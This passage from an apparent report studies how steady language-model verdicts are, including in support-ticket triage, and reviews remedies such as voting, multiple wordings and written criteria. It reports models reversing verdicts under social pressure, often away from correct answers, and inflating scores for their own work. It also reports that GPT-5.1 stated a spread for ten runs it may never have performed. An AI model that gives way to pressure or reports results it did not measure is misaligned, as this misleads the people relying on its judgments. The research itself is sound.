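Asking a model for its reasons again has a similar weakness. When a model reversed its verdict, its new explanation overlapped with the original by only 23% on average. Dutta and Moharir interpret the low overlap as a sign that the models were justifying a new verdict rather than correcting a specific error, although some difference is natural because different answers need different reasons.

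### Asking "Are you sure?"

Another check is to question the verdict and see whether the model keeps it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested this on nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models judged material such as unsafe requests, toxic comments and text that may have been written by AI. The researchers then challenged each verdict up to ten times in the same conversation. The table shows how many verdicts differed from the original after the first and tenth challenges. Verdicts given as a score from 1 to 5 generally had to move by at least two points to count as different.

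| Challenge | Yes-or-no verdicts: first | Yes-or-no verdicts: tenth | Scores: first | Scores: tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Appeal to expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% | 6.2% | 12.7% |
| False claim that three reviewers disagree | 32.3% | 43.5% | 22.0% | 39.6% |
| Arguments from another model | 30.5% | 54.5% | 10.2% | 44.5% |

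When the researchers repeated the prompt or made trivial changes to it, each model changed only 2% to 9% of its verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 changed the fewest, at 2%, but changed 44% under sustained pressure. A model may back down because the case is close or because the model tends to give way to users, and a reader can't tell which from the reply.

A model's reaction to a challenge is also weak evidence of whether its original verdict was right. Across the first four kinds of challenge and a mixture of them, 56% to 63% of changes moved away from the correct answer. Random changes would produce a similar split if about 60% of the original verdicts were right, which is plausible because the researchers chose difficult cases.

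In Dutta and Moharir's study, 68% of the models' original verdicts matched human preferences. When challenged, the models reversed 45% of the verdicts that matched and 54% of those that didn't. These figures imply that the original verdict matched human preferences in about 64% of the cases where the model reversed it and about 72% of those where the model kept it. A team lead who saw the model reverse its verdict would therefore still do better to keep the first verdict than to accept the second.

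Whether a verdict changes depends heavily on how the reader asks the model to reconsider. None of Dutta and Moharir's 200 verdicts changed after a neutral request, but 74% did after a claim that experts disagreed. These challenges always favoured the answer the model had rejected. When the researchers chose which answer to favour regardless of the original verdict, only 19.4% of verdicts changed. The rates in *Jagged Judges* are probably also higher than a company would see on ordinary cases. On an unselected sample from one of the datasets, they were 5 to 13 percentage points lower for every kind of challenge except arguments from another model, for which they were about the same.

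A reader can still learn something from whether a model backs down when challenged. In *Jagged Judges*, cases whose verdicts changed between identical runs also tended to change under pressure, with a correlation of about 0.42. But running the same prompt again in a new conversation is a more direct test of whether the model would repeat its verdict, because a follow-up question adds the model's first answer and the user's doubt to the prompt.

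### Where confidence does track steadiness

The best evidence for using confidence to judge how steady a verdict is comes from Jev and other decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of them by adding details that should not affect a verdict, such as a claim that most people preferred one answer. In most of the tests, 30% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3% of those above 0.9. The odds of a change roughly halved with each additional 0.1 of probability.

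A company using such a model could send the low-probability cases to a person, but this is harder with a chatbot. *Jagged Judges* notes that many providers no longer reveal the probabilities of individual words, and when a model reasons first, its reasoning may already have determined the verdict by the time it writes one. In the earlier example, opening the rationale with the renewal raised the chance of "escalate" from 60% to 75%. By the end of a memo that argues for escalation, the probability could be close to 100%.

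Even the decision models' probabilities were not always reliable. On one of the two sets of questions, Solar Decide was 90% sure on average but chose the preferred answer only 67% of the time. Some changes also reversed confident verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. This test changed the tone of the answers being compared, so the result may not apply to emotional customer complaints, which are common in support tickets.

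## Is a changing verdict a fault when experts disagree too?

Suppose 100 competent support managers read the ticket about the failed invoice export, and 55 of them would escalate it. A model that recommends escalation in 55% of runs matches their split. A model that recommended it every time would be steadier, but it would make the case look clearer than it is. On this view, a split verdict reflects the ticket's ambiguity rather than a defect in the model. Defenders of the model can add that companies already rely on people, who contradict each other and themselves.

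### How much professionals disagree

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" to mean unwanted variation in judgments that should be the same. They measure it with a "noise audit", which gives identical cases to many people. Their 2021 article *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’* describes a 2015 audit in which 48 underwriters at a large insurance company set premiums for realistic summaries of risks, as they did in their jobs. The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55% of the pair's average premium. If that average was $10,000, one customer would pay $7,250 and the other $12,750, when the executives expected something like $9,500 and $10,500.

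Other audits gave similar results. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that the company's claims adjusters differed by a median of 43% on identical claims. Analysts at an investment firm who valued the same company from the same accounts differed by 44% on average, Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly in *Sounding the alarm on system noise*.

These figures compare different people, whereas repeat consistency compares a model with itself. According to a review on Econlib, the book *Noise* divides noise into three parts. Occasion noise is one person's variation from one time to another. Level noise arises because some people are stricter than others, and pattern noise because people are strict about different things. Only occasion noise resembles a model's variation between identical runs, so the 55% figure is not a benchmark for repeat consistency.

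A company that sends every ticket to one model could get more uniform decisions, even if the model sometimes contradicts itself, because it avoids the differences in strictness between its staff. Kahneman went further in Issues in Science and Technology's *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (2022), calling algorithms "noise-free" because they give the same answer when presented with the same problem twice. This is true of a fixed scoring formula, but often not of a language model.

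Noise in human judgments also doesn't make a model's noise acceptable. Kahneman considered variation of about 10% tolerable where judgment matters, but thought an insurer with 50% should "go back to the drawing board". The audits help a company decide whether a person or a model should handle its tickets. However, the underwriting figure comes from only one company, and Kahneman called the book premature because so much research remained to be done.

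### Models and experts scoring the same work

*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at Visa, compared model judges with people who work on payment risk. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each explained what makes some kinds of merchant riskier than others, using examples from grocery stores to telemarketers. The models then scored all five explanations out of 10, as did 26 experts from a payment network who did not know which model had written which explanation.

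The models scored the explanations an average of 0.46 points higher than the experts did, and 23 of the 25 combinations of judge and explanation scored above the expert average. When the models weren't shown who wrote each explanation, the gap was still 0.43 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own explanation 1.14 points higher than the experts did, while GPT-5.1 scored its own almost exactly as they did.

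The experts also disagreed with one another. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.67 to 0.88, depending on the explanation, so a typical model's scores could have come from a slightly generous expert. But most of the differences between individual experts cancel out in an average of 26 people, which has a standard error of about 0.15, while the average of the five models is still 0.46 above the experts' average. If a company chose a pass mark from its experts' scores and had these models apply it, too much work would pass.

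GPT-5.1's scores for Claude's explanation had a standard deviation of 0.12 over ten runs, compared with 0.76 among the 26 experts. This doesn't show that the model is steadier than the experts, because the first figure describes one model's repeat runs and the second describes differences between people. GPT-5.1 was also prompted to carry out the ten runs itself and report their average and spread, so it may have written 0.12 without anyone measuring the variation.

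This part of the study involved rating merchants' risk, not approving or rejecting them. The researchers compared the models' ratings with four years of payment data and found rank correlations between 0.49 and 0.77. All five models rated grocery stores very low risk. They disagreed about whether dating services were high or very high risk, which the researchers accept as a difference over a fuzzy boundary. But some models rated merchants very high risk when the payment data showed low risk. Ambiguity doesn't excuse those ratings, but they might have looked like reasonable differences of opinion without the payment data, and support teams rarely have a comparable check.

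The comparison of research proposals by Ma and colleagues appears to show that models agree with each other far more than people do. Two models and two human researchers judged the same 150 comparisons, which came from ten topics:

| | Two models | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 82.0% | 44.0% |
| One called a tie, the other chose a proposal | 11.3% | 46.0% |
| Opposite choices | 6.7% | 10.0% |

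Most of the gap comes from ties. One researcher called a tie in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, while the other researcher and both models did so in at most 17%. On clarity, the two researchers gave the same answer only 20% of the time but never made opposite choices. The researchers made opposite choices 15 times and the models 10 times, a difference too small to show that the models agree more about which proposal is better.

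The procedure also favoured the models. Ma and colleagues combined each model's verdicts from both orders, which removes some of the variation, while the human researchers ranked the proposals only once, four at a time. A researcher who calls a tie is also reporting that the case is close, which a salesperson choosing between two leads would want to know.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

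When two judges agree, the answer is more likely to be right only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose each of two judges answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly:

| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 75% |
| Only one right | 32% | 10% |
| Both wrong | 4% | 15% |
| **How often they agree** | 68% | 90% |
| **Chance that an agreed answer is right** | 94% | 83% |

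The judges in the right-hand column agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Current models are probably more like these judges. Developers train them on similar data with similar methods, so it is unsurprising that they perform similarly on individual questions, according to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025). In Hoffman's study, for example, six models all got the same five contracts wrong. The generous scores in the Visa study are another example.

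People share mistakes too, especially if they talk before giving their own judgments. In Sibony's example, the boss gives her forecast first in a meeting and the others gradually move toward it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the forecast is right. On a judgment call, there may be no mistake to detect, and agreement between two models shows only that they apply a similar standard, which may differ from the company's.

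### Should identical tickets get the same verdict?

Suppose two customers with identical accounts send the same complaint, and the model escalates only one complaint. Either verdict might be defensible on its own, but nothing about the customers justifies the difference. The abstract of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021) gives almost the same example, a company where the outcome of a complaint depends on who happens to handle it. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* applies the same point to equal treatment under the law and fairness for people buying insurance.

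This is a good reply to the objection from ambiguity because it doesn't assume that either verdict is wrong. Both customers did have the same 55% chance of escalation, as in a fair lottery, and a lottery makes sense when the support manager has time for only one of them. But the model judges each ticket without knowing about the other, so it would escalate exactly one of the two only 49.5% of the time, and otherwise both or neither.

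The argument is weaker for the sales leads. Customers who pay the same fee can reasonably expect the same service, but a lead has no claim to a phone call. An inconsistent choice costs the company revenue, though not much if the leads are worth nearly the same. The argument applies differently to the manufacturer. It has only one contract, but two of its buyers could negotiate from opposite readings of the same cap.

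Companies also sometimes want variety. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* distinguishes situations where diversity of opinion is valuable from systems that should speak with "one voice", such as those that set insurance premiums. Several suggestions would help a team looking for ways to repair the invoice export, but its customers would gain nothing from having more than one escalation policy.

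Kahneman found that judges dislike uniform sentencing, partly because every case has its own circumstances. He accepts that a decisive fact should change the outcome, but argues that people tend to give lesser details the wrong weight. The hospital customer mentioned earlier may be a proper exception, but an exception is harder to justify for a customer who just writes more angrily.

### Can a colleague be held to a position?

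A team lead who doubts a colleague's decision can ask for reasons, raise objections and expect the colleague to take the same position tomorrow. A model in a new conversation has no access to yesterday's verdict unless someone supplies it. It may also change its verdict when challenged, for reasons unrelated to the case, as the previous section showed.

But a colleague's reasons may not explain the decision either. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders Assessment* (2026) had experts and language models rate people's level of functioning and decide whether to grant them disability benefits. The ratings and decisions should be related, but the study found no statistically significant relationship between them in either group. This doesn't prove there was none, but knowing an expert's rating would have been little help in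 predicting their decision. Experts who described themselves as more intellectually humble were no more consistent between their ratings and decisions.

A colleague's confidence is also a poor guide. Kahneman says that underwriters become more confident with experience, even though they never find out whether they set the right premium. In his account, their confidence comes from agreeing with themselves when they remember a similar case and feel like deciding the new one the same way. This agreement is no better evidence that they are right than a model giving the same verdict ten times.

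People still differ from models in that they can be held responsible. A manager can tell a colleague not to escalate tickets that have a workaround, and hold them responsible if they escalate another. With a model, someone has to put the rule in every prompt or build it into the software. People therefore have an advantage when a company needs commitments, but their advantage is much less certain when it needs true explanations.

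### Does the split describe the case or the wording?

If a 55–45 split reflects how ambiguous the ticket is, the split is the useful answer, and a memo that only recommends escalation omits it. A single manager's verdict omits it too. The insurer didn't know how much its underwriters disagreed until the audit. Rerunning a prompt is much cheaper than asking 48 underwriters, so this information is easier to get from a model, provided that the model's split reflects real ambiguity in the case.

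The split in a model's verdicts need not match the split among people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared people and models on three versions of a case, one each about a firefighter, a butcher and a construction worker. Respondents could endorse a "Bayesian" judgment, which considers what is statistically likely, or an egalitarian one. Between 36% and 42% of people endorsed the Bayesian judgment in each version. Claude endorsed it in 61.4% of trials for the firefighter, 0% for the butcher and 1% for the construction worker, so its answers about the butcher gave no sign that people disagree. GPT-4o, an older model, endorsed it in 0%, 4.3% and 43.8% of trials, respectively.

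Even a split that looks right may come from the wording. Here are two invented tickets, each run many times with two equivalent questions:

| Share of runs recommending escalation | "Should we escalate?" | "Does this need escalating?" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket 1 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Ticket 2 | 95% | 15% | 55% |

The variance of a yes-or-no verdict with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.2475 for both tickets when the runs are combined. That total is the average variance within each wording plus the variance between the wordings' probabilities. For Ticket 1, all of it is within the wordings, so the split might reflect the considerations on each side. For Ticket 2, 0.0875 is within the wordings and 0.16 is between them, so about 65% of the variance comes from how the team lead phrased the question.

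Trivial changes alter models' verdicts. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added informal language to texts that models judged. The models that the researchers ran themselves used no random word choice. Fillers from several varieties of English changed 12.0% of a Llama judge's verdicts, while single types of change altered only about 2% of a GPT judge's. When Ma and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, Claude Opus 4.8 kept its decision 72% to 76% of the time on significance and clarity. Some of its decisions would probably have changed on an identical repeat, but the order has no bearing on which proposal is clearer.

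The freelancers in *Prompt Lottery* also changed some verdicts when the instructions changed, and Sibony and Kahneman cite evidence that judges' sentences vary with the outside temperature. But in the disability study, neither the order of the information nor the type of photograph affected the experts' or the models' decisions.

If a filler word changes a model's verdict, that still suggests the case is close for that model, even though the filler is no reason to decide either way. Deleting the workaround, as in the previous section, can show whether the split also reflects the facts. If Ticket 1 stays at 55% both without the workaround and with the renewal two years away, we can learn very little about the ticket from the split.

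## What makes verdicts steadier, and what does not?

Each remedy deals with only some of the reasons a verdict changes. Running a prompt several times evens out random word choice and rounding, and combining several wordings does the same for phrasing. Adding missing facts or rules leaves the model less to fill in. None of these keeps verdicts the same when a new version replaces the model, so a company still has to rescore an anchor set after an upgrade. Setting the temperature to zero is at best a partial remedy, as earlier sections explained.

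### Repeating the prompt and taking a majority

Suppose the team lead runs the support ticket five times and follows the majority. If the model recommends escalation in 60% of runs, the chance that at least three of the five do so is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

The table gives the same calculation for other tickets and shows how often two people would get the same verdict if each ran the prompt once or if each took the majority verdict from five runs.

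| Usual verdict in one run | Usual verdict in a majority of five | Two single runs agree | Two majorities agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 51% | 52% |
| 60% | 68% | 52% | 57% |
| 75% | 90% | 63% | 81% |
| 90% | 99% | 82% | 98% |

Voting helps least on the closest cases. If a model gives its usual verdict in 60% of runs, it would take about 65 runs for the majority to match that verdict 95% of the time. The count of verdicts is often more useful than the majority, because the team lead can see from a 3–2 split that the case may be close.

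Repetition also doesn't remove the effect of wording, and can make it larger. In the earlier example of a close case, one wording got "yes" in 35% of runs and another in 73%. If each verdict is instead the majority of five runs, these rates become 24% and 88%. Two colleagues who each repeat their own wording would therefore disagree more often than if they had each asked once.

A majority is no more correct than the model's usual verdict. If the support manager would not escalate the ticket, taking the majority of five verdicts raises the chance of a wrong verdict from 60% to 68%.

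*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested this kind of voting by sampling the same judge several times at a temperature of 0.7. On LLMBar, the set of misleading comparisons, Qwen3 1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight of the 419 questions. The additional votes mostly repeated the first vote's errors. For the Qwen3 models, the correlation between the votes' errors was 0.944 to 0.972, where 1 would mean that the votes were always wrong on the same questions.

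This judge is an odd example because it was wrong more often than right. Five independent votes, each 46.3% accurate, would have produced a correct majority only 43% of the time. The results for all the juries are better evidence. On LLMBar, predictions that assumed independent votes missed a jury's accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points, while predictions that allowed for the correlation between votes missed it by 0.8.

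*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the average of N votes varies:

variance = p(1 − p) / N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of each vote and ρ is the average correlation between votes. Dividing N by the last bracket gives the number of independent votes with the same variance. With a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.95), or about 1.04 independent votes.

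### Adding other models to the vote

Different models make more varied mistakes than repeated runs of one model, but they still make many of the same ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the average error correlation among ten judges was 0.21, so together they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. By the same formula, a hundred judges with that correlation would be worth fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families were worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent ones.

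Choosing only the best models can make the judges' errors more correlated. The most accurate judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had an error correlation of 0.56 and made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Of the combinations tested, a mix of leading and open models gave the most accurate majority verdicts.

A majority can also outvote the one model that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On a judgment call, the company would have only its own policy for deciding which model to trust.

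A panel of AI judges can give slightly steadier verdicts than its best member alone. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time and in both orders. They counted a judge as inconsistent on a pair if its verdict changed with the order. The six answers came from models of very different ability for the easy pairs, and from a single model for the hard pairs. A panel of three strong judges was inconsistent on 6.7% of the easy pairs and 24.5% of the hard ones, compared with 7.2% and 25.0% for its best member.

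Having copies of one model debate the answers increased inconsistency in three of four comparisons. For Qwen3 4B on easy pairs, it rose from 12.9% to 33.4%.

### Combining several wordings

A company can stop staff from rewording a question by giving everyone the same template. Verdicts will then agree more often, but they will depend on whichever wording the company happened to choose. Combining several wordings reduces that dependence.

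Subasic and colleagues, who measured how five wordings of the same instruction changed judges' verdicts, also designed a cheaper way to combine them. It works as follows:

1. A small classifier, trained on about 370,000 earlier judgments, reads the prompt and the case. It predicts whether the first wording's verdict will match the verdict that more than half of the five wordings would give.
2. If the classifier predicts a match, the system runs only the first wording and keeps its verdict.
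3. Otherwise, the system runs more wordings. It can stop after three if they all agree.
4. If no verdict has more than half of the votes after five wordings, the case has no consensus.

The team reports that this method recovers 86% of the decisions that all five wordings would produce, using an average of 1.99 calls instead of five. Scores may require more calls. To calculate 1.99, the team assumed that 69.42% of all cases would need only one call, but that figure is the share of *stable* cases that the classifier recognised. On tasks with more than two possible verdicts, the first wording matched the consensus only 44% of the time. Combining that 44% with the classifier's error rates gives an average of about three calls.

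When the verdict was a score, 41% of cases had no majority even after five wordings. The team's strictest method leaves such cases out. Its verdicts correlated with human ratings at 0.55 to 0.63 on three datasets, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for a plain average of the five scores. Part of that advantage probably comes from dropping the hardest cases. When the team kept those cases and used their average scores, the method beat the plain average on only one of the three datasets.

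The team also did not compare five wordings with five runs of one wording, so some of the gain may come just from asking more times.

On yes-or-no tasks, the verdict from the first wording matched the majority 94.7% of the time, and the researchers conclude that combining wordings is hardly worthwhile there. But if five verdicts were decided by coin toss, the first would still match the majority 69% of the time, and an average of 94.7% can hide lower agreement on close cases. For its escalation question, the support team could skip the classifier, run three wordings, and send a ticket to a person whenever the verdicts differ.

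### Supplying what the prompt leaves out

Asking the model again or rewording the question does not help if the model has the wrong information about the case. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) studies a clear example: an investor's willingness to take risks. In a US survey, 41% of households gave a different answer to the same question about risk two years later. The researchers gave seven recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the details of 800 of these households and asked what share of its savings each should put in stocks. They changed only the answer about risk.

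The recommended share moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Repeating the identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. A company that tested the models only by repeating prompts would have missed most of the variation. Setting the temperature to zero made no detectable difference to the effect of the changed answer.

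Some households really had changed their minds, so good advice should not ignore a new answer. The researchers tested this with 200 households in three scripted situations. The client either repeats an earlier answer, picks a neighbouring answer by mistake and says so when asked, or picks the same neighbouring answer deliberately. Unless the client is asked about the new answer, the prompts for the mistake and the deliberate change are identical, so no model can treat them differently.

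| | Change in advice after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once |
|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Tell the model that such answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Ask one clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

The warning made the models less responsive to both mistakes and real changes. In the main test, it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk. Similarly, if a support team told its model that customers exaggerate, the model might play down real emergencies as well as exaggerated ones.

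Adding three general questions about investing did not help much either. It reduced the effect of a changed answer for six models, but it also made the advice for different clients more alike. The clarifying question worked because the reply settled the specific point in doubt. For the support ticket, a similar question might be "Can the customer send all her invoices on time with the workaround?"

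The 1.9 points are a best case, because the script supplied the question and the client's reply was always clear. Bakshi and colleagues did not test whether a model would recognise when to ask, or what happens when the client isn't sure.

#### Costs and criteria for the support ticket

The team lead can supply some missing information without asking the customer. Suppose an hour of the support manager's time costs $80 and the account brings in $10,800 a year. Escalating pays for itself if it lowers the chance of losing the customer by more than 80 / 10,800, or about 0.7 percentage points.

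The model still has to estimate how much escalating would help, but small changes in that estimate now matter less. At five percentage points, escalating is worth $540. If another wording halved the estimate, escalating would still be worth $270, well above its $80 cost. However, in the earlier cost experiment, stating the costs helped one model much more than another, so the team would need to test its own model.

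The calculation also has an awkward result. It would justify escalating almost any serious complaint from a customer of this size, and the manager can't handle them all. The company therefore needs a rule about which complaints come first. It might add this to the prompt:

> Escalate today if at least two of these are true: the customer has reported the same fault three times in 30 days; the renewal is within 60 days; the customer has mentioned leaving. This rule applies even if there is a workaround.

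The ticket meets all three conditions. In the earlier formula for the effect of wording, its lean was about 0.4, so a push of −0.8 lowered the probability of escalation from 60% to 40%. If the rule raised the lean to 3.4 (an invented figure), the same push would lower the probability only from 97% to 93%.

Written criteria change which cases are close. A ticket would now be close if it clearly met one condition and arguably met another because the customer wrote that she was "running out of patience". But the team could see exactly what the doubt was about and add an example to the rule.

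Feng and colleagues tested a weaker form of this remedy by having judges write their own criteria once for each question, then use them for every pair of answers. Inconsistency between the two orders fell by 16.1%, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. Criteria that a model writes for itself may differ from the company's and may change from one day to the next, so the company should write and keep its own.

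### Explaining before deciding

Asking a model for its reasons before its verdict could make the verdict steadier, because the model can work through the criteria first. But a longer answer also leaves more room for random variation.

In Feng and colleagues' main test, the judges explained their reasoning and then gave a verdict. In a follow-up, they gave only the verdict. Explaining first made 10 of the 13 judges more consistent on easy pairs, but only 7 of the 13 on hard ones. These are some of the results for hard pairs:

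| Judge | Inconsistent when explaining first | Inconsistent when giving only a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 41.3% | 64.9% |

The hard pairs are the better guide to close business cases, and on those the effect depends on the model, so a company would have to try both formats. Graduate students were also inconsistent on 33.2% of a sample of hard pairs when different students judged the two orders.

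More reasoning does not reliably make verdicts steadier. Raising the reasoning setting made gpt-oss-120B somewhat more consistent in this study and helped all four models in the gambling experiment, but it did not help in Madur's test of reworded moral questions. All 13 judges in the table's source date from 2025 or earlier.

### Splitting the question into parts

As in the customer service system described earlier, the model could report only whether each of the three conditions is true, and ordinary software could apply the rule.

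How much this helps depends on the rule. Suppose all three conditions are true, and the model recognises each one in 95% of runs, independently of the others. The ticket is then escalated in about 86% of runs (0.95³) if the rule requires all three conditions, and in more than 99% if any two are enough. A rule with many required conditions could produce less steady verdicts than a single question would.

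There is little direct evidence on splitting judgment calls in this way. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) comes closest, because it used one step to write advice and another to turn the text into numbers. It repeated both steps and found that most of the variation arose when the model wrote new advice, and less when it converted a fixed text into a number. This suggests that splitting helps only if the model no longer has to weigh the considerations itself. If the last step asks the model to "consider all of the above and decide", most of the variation may remain.

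### Training a model to be consistent

A company with its own model can train it to give similar answers to equivalent prompts. Prabhune and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, using questions about jobs and investments. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether the person was male or female. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores several answers together and makes the ones that beat the group's average more likely. Each score was

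reward = α × information + β × stability

where α and β add up to 1. Information was the entropy of the answer's text, a measure of how varied its symbols are, and stability was higher when the answers to the two prompts had similar entropy.

After training, the average gap in entropy between the male and female versions fell from 0.06 to almost zero on job questions, and from 0.21 to 0.03 on investment questions. But neither original gap was statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.16), so the averages don't establish that there was a real inconsistency to remove. Entropy is also a limited measure because, as noted earlier, opposite recommendations can score almost the same.

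Feng and colleagues found that five of six judges trained on examples of human preferences were more consistent on hard pairs than the models they had started from. The share of hard pairs judged inconsistently fell from 81.5% to 52.8% for M-Prometheus 7B, but rose from 68.7% to 75.7% for JudgeLRM 3B. Even after training, M-Prometheus was about twice as inconsistent as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no such special training. Most companies would probably find it easier to start with a better general model and written criteria.

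### A check with 600 calls

A company can use 30 past cases to test how steady its own prompt is. The support team would choose tickets for which it knows the manager's decision, including about ten that staff found difficult. It would write the escalation question in four ways that staff might use, and run each wording five times on every ticket, each time in a new conversation. That makes 30 × 4 × 5 = 600 calls. Bakshi and colleagues paid $59.88 for 28,000 requests, so at their average price the test would cost about $1.30. Long tickets or expensive models would raise the cost.

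Each ticket then has 20 verdicts, from which the team can calculate three things:

- **Repeat consistency:** the share of the 40 pairs of runs with the same wording that have the same verdict.
- **Rephrasing consistency:** the share of the 150 pairs of runs with different wordings that have the same verdict.
- **Agreement with policy:** whether the most common verdict matches the manager's decision.

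Here are four invented tickets:

| Ticket | "Escalate" verdicts out of five, by wording | Repeat consistency | Rephrasing consistency | Manager's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 100% | Escalate |
| 2 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 50% | 47% | Escalate |
| 3 | 5, 5, 0, 5 | 100% | 50% | Do not escalate |
| 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 100% | 100% | Do not escalate |

The verdict on ticket 2 changes even when the wording stays the same, so the team should look for a missing fact or criterion. The verdict on ticket 3 changes only when the wording does, so the team should find out what the third version implies that the others do not. Until the team has fixed the prompt, a person should decide tickets like these two.

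One differing verdict in 20 runs is a weak reason to involve a person, because even a ticket that gets the same verdict in 98% of runs has a one-in-three chance of producing at least one exception in 20. A reasonable starting rule is to send a ticket to a person if three or more of its 20 verdicts differ from the most common one. Fewer than 1% of tickets with that 98% consistency would meet the rule by chance.

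Making 20 calls may be too slow for new tickets. The team could instead run each of the four wordings once and send the ticket to a person unless all four verdicts match. This would catch 87% of tickets on which every wording has a 55% chance of "escalate", but would also needlessly send a person about 8% of tickets on which that chance is 98%.

Ticket 4 would pass every consistency test, but the model's verdict is the opposite of the manager's. The team should therefore count needless and missed escalations separately before it trusts the prompt. It also shouldn't keep editing the prompt until the same 30 tickets look good, because an instruction such as "if in doubt, escalate" could make all 600 verdicts agree and send the manager every complaint. The team should test a revised prompt on new tickets. Even if the model matched the manager on 30 new tickets, it could still be wrong on almost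 one in ten tickets of the same kind.
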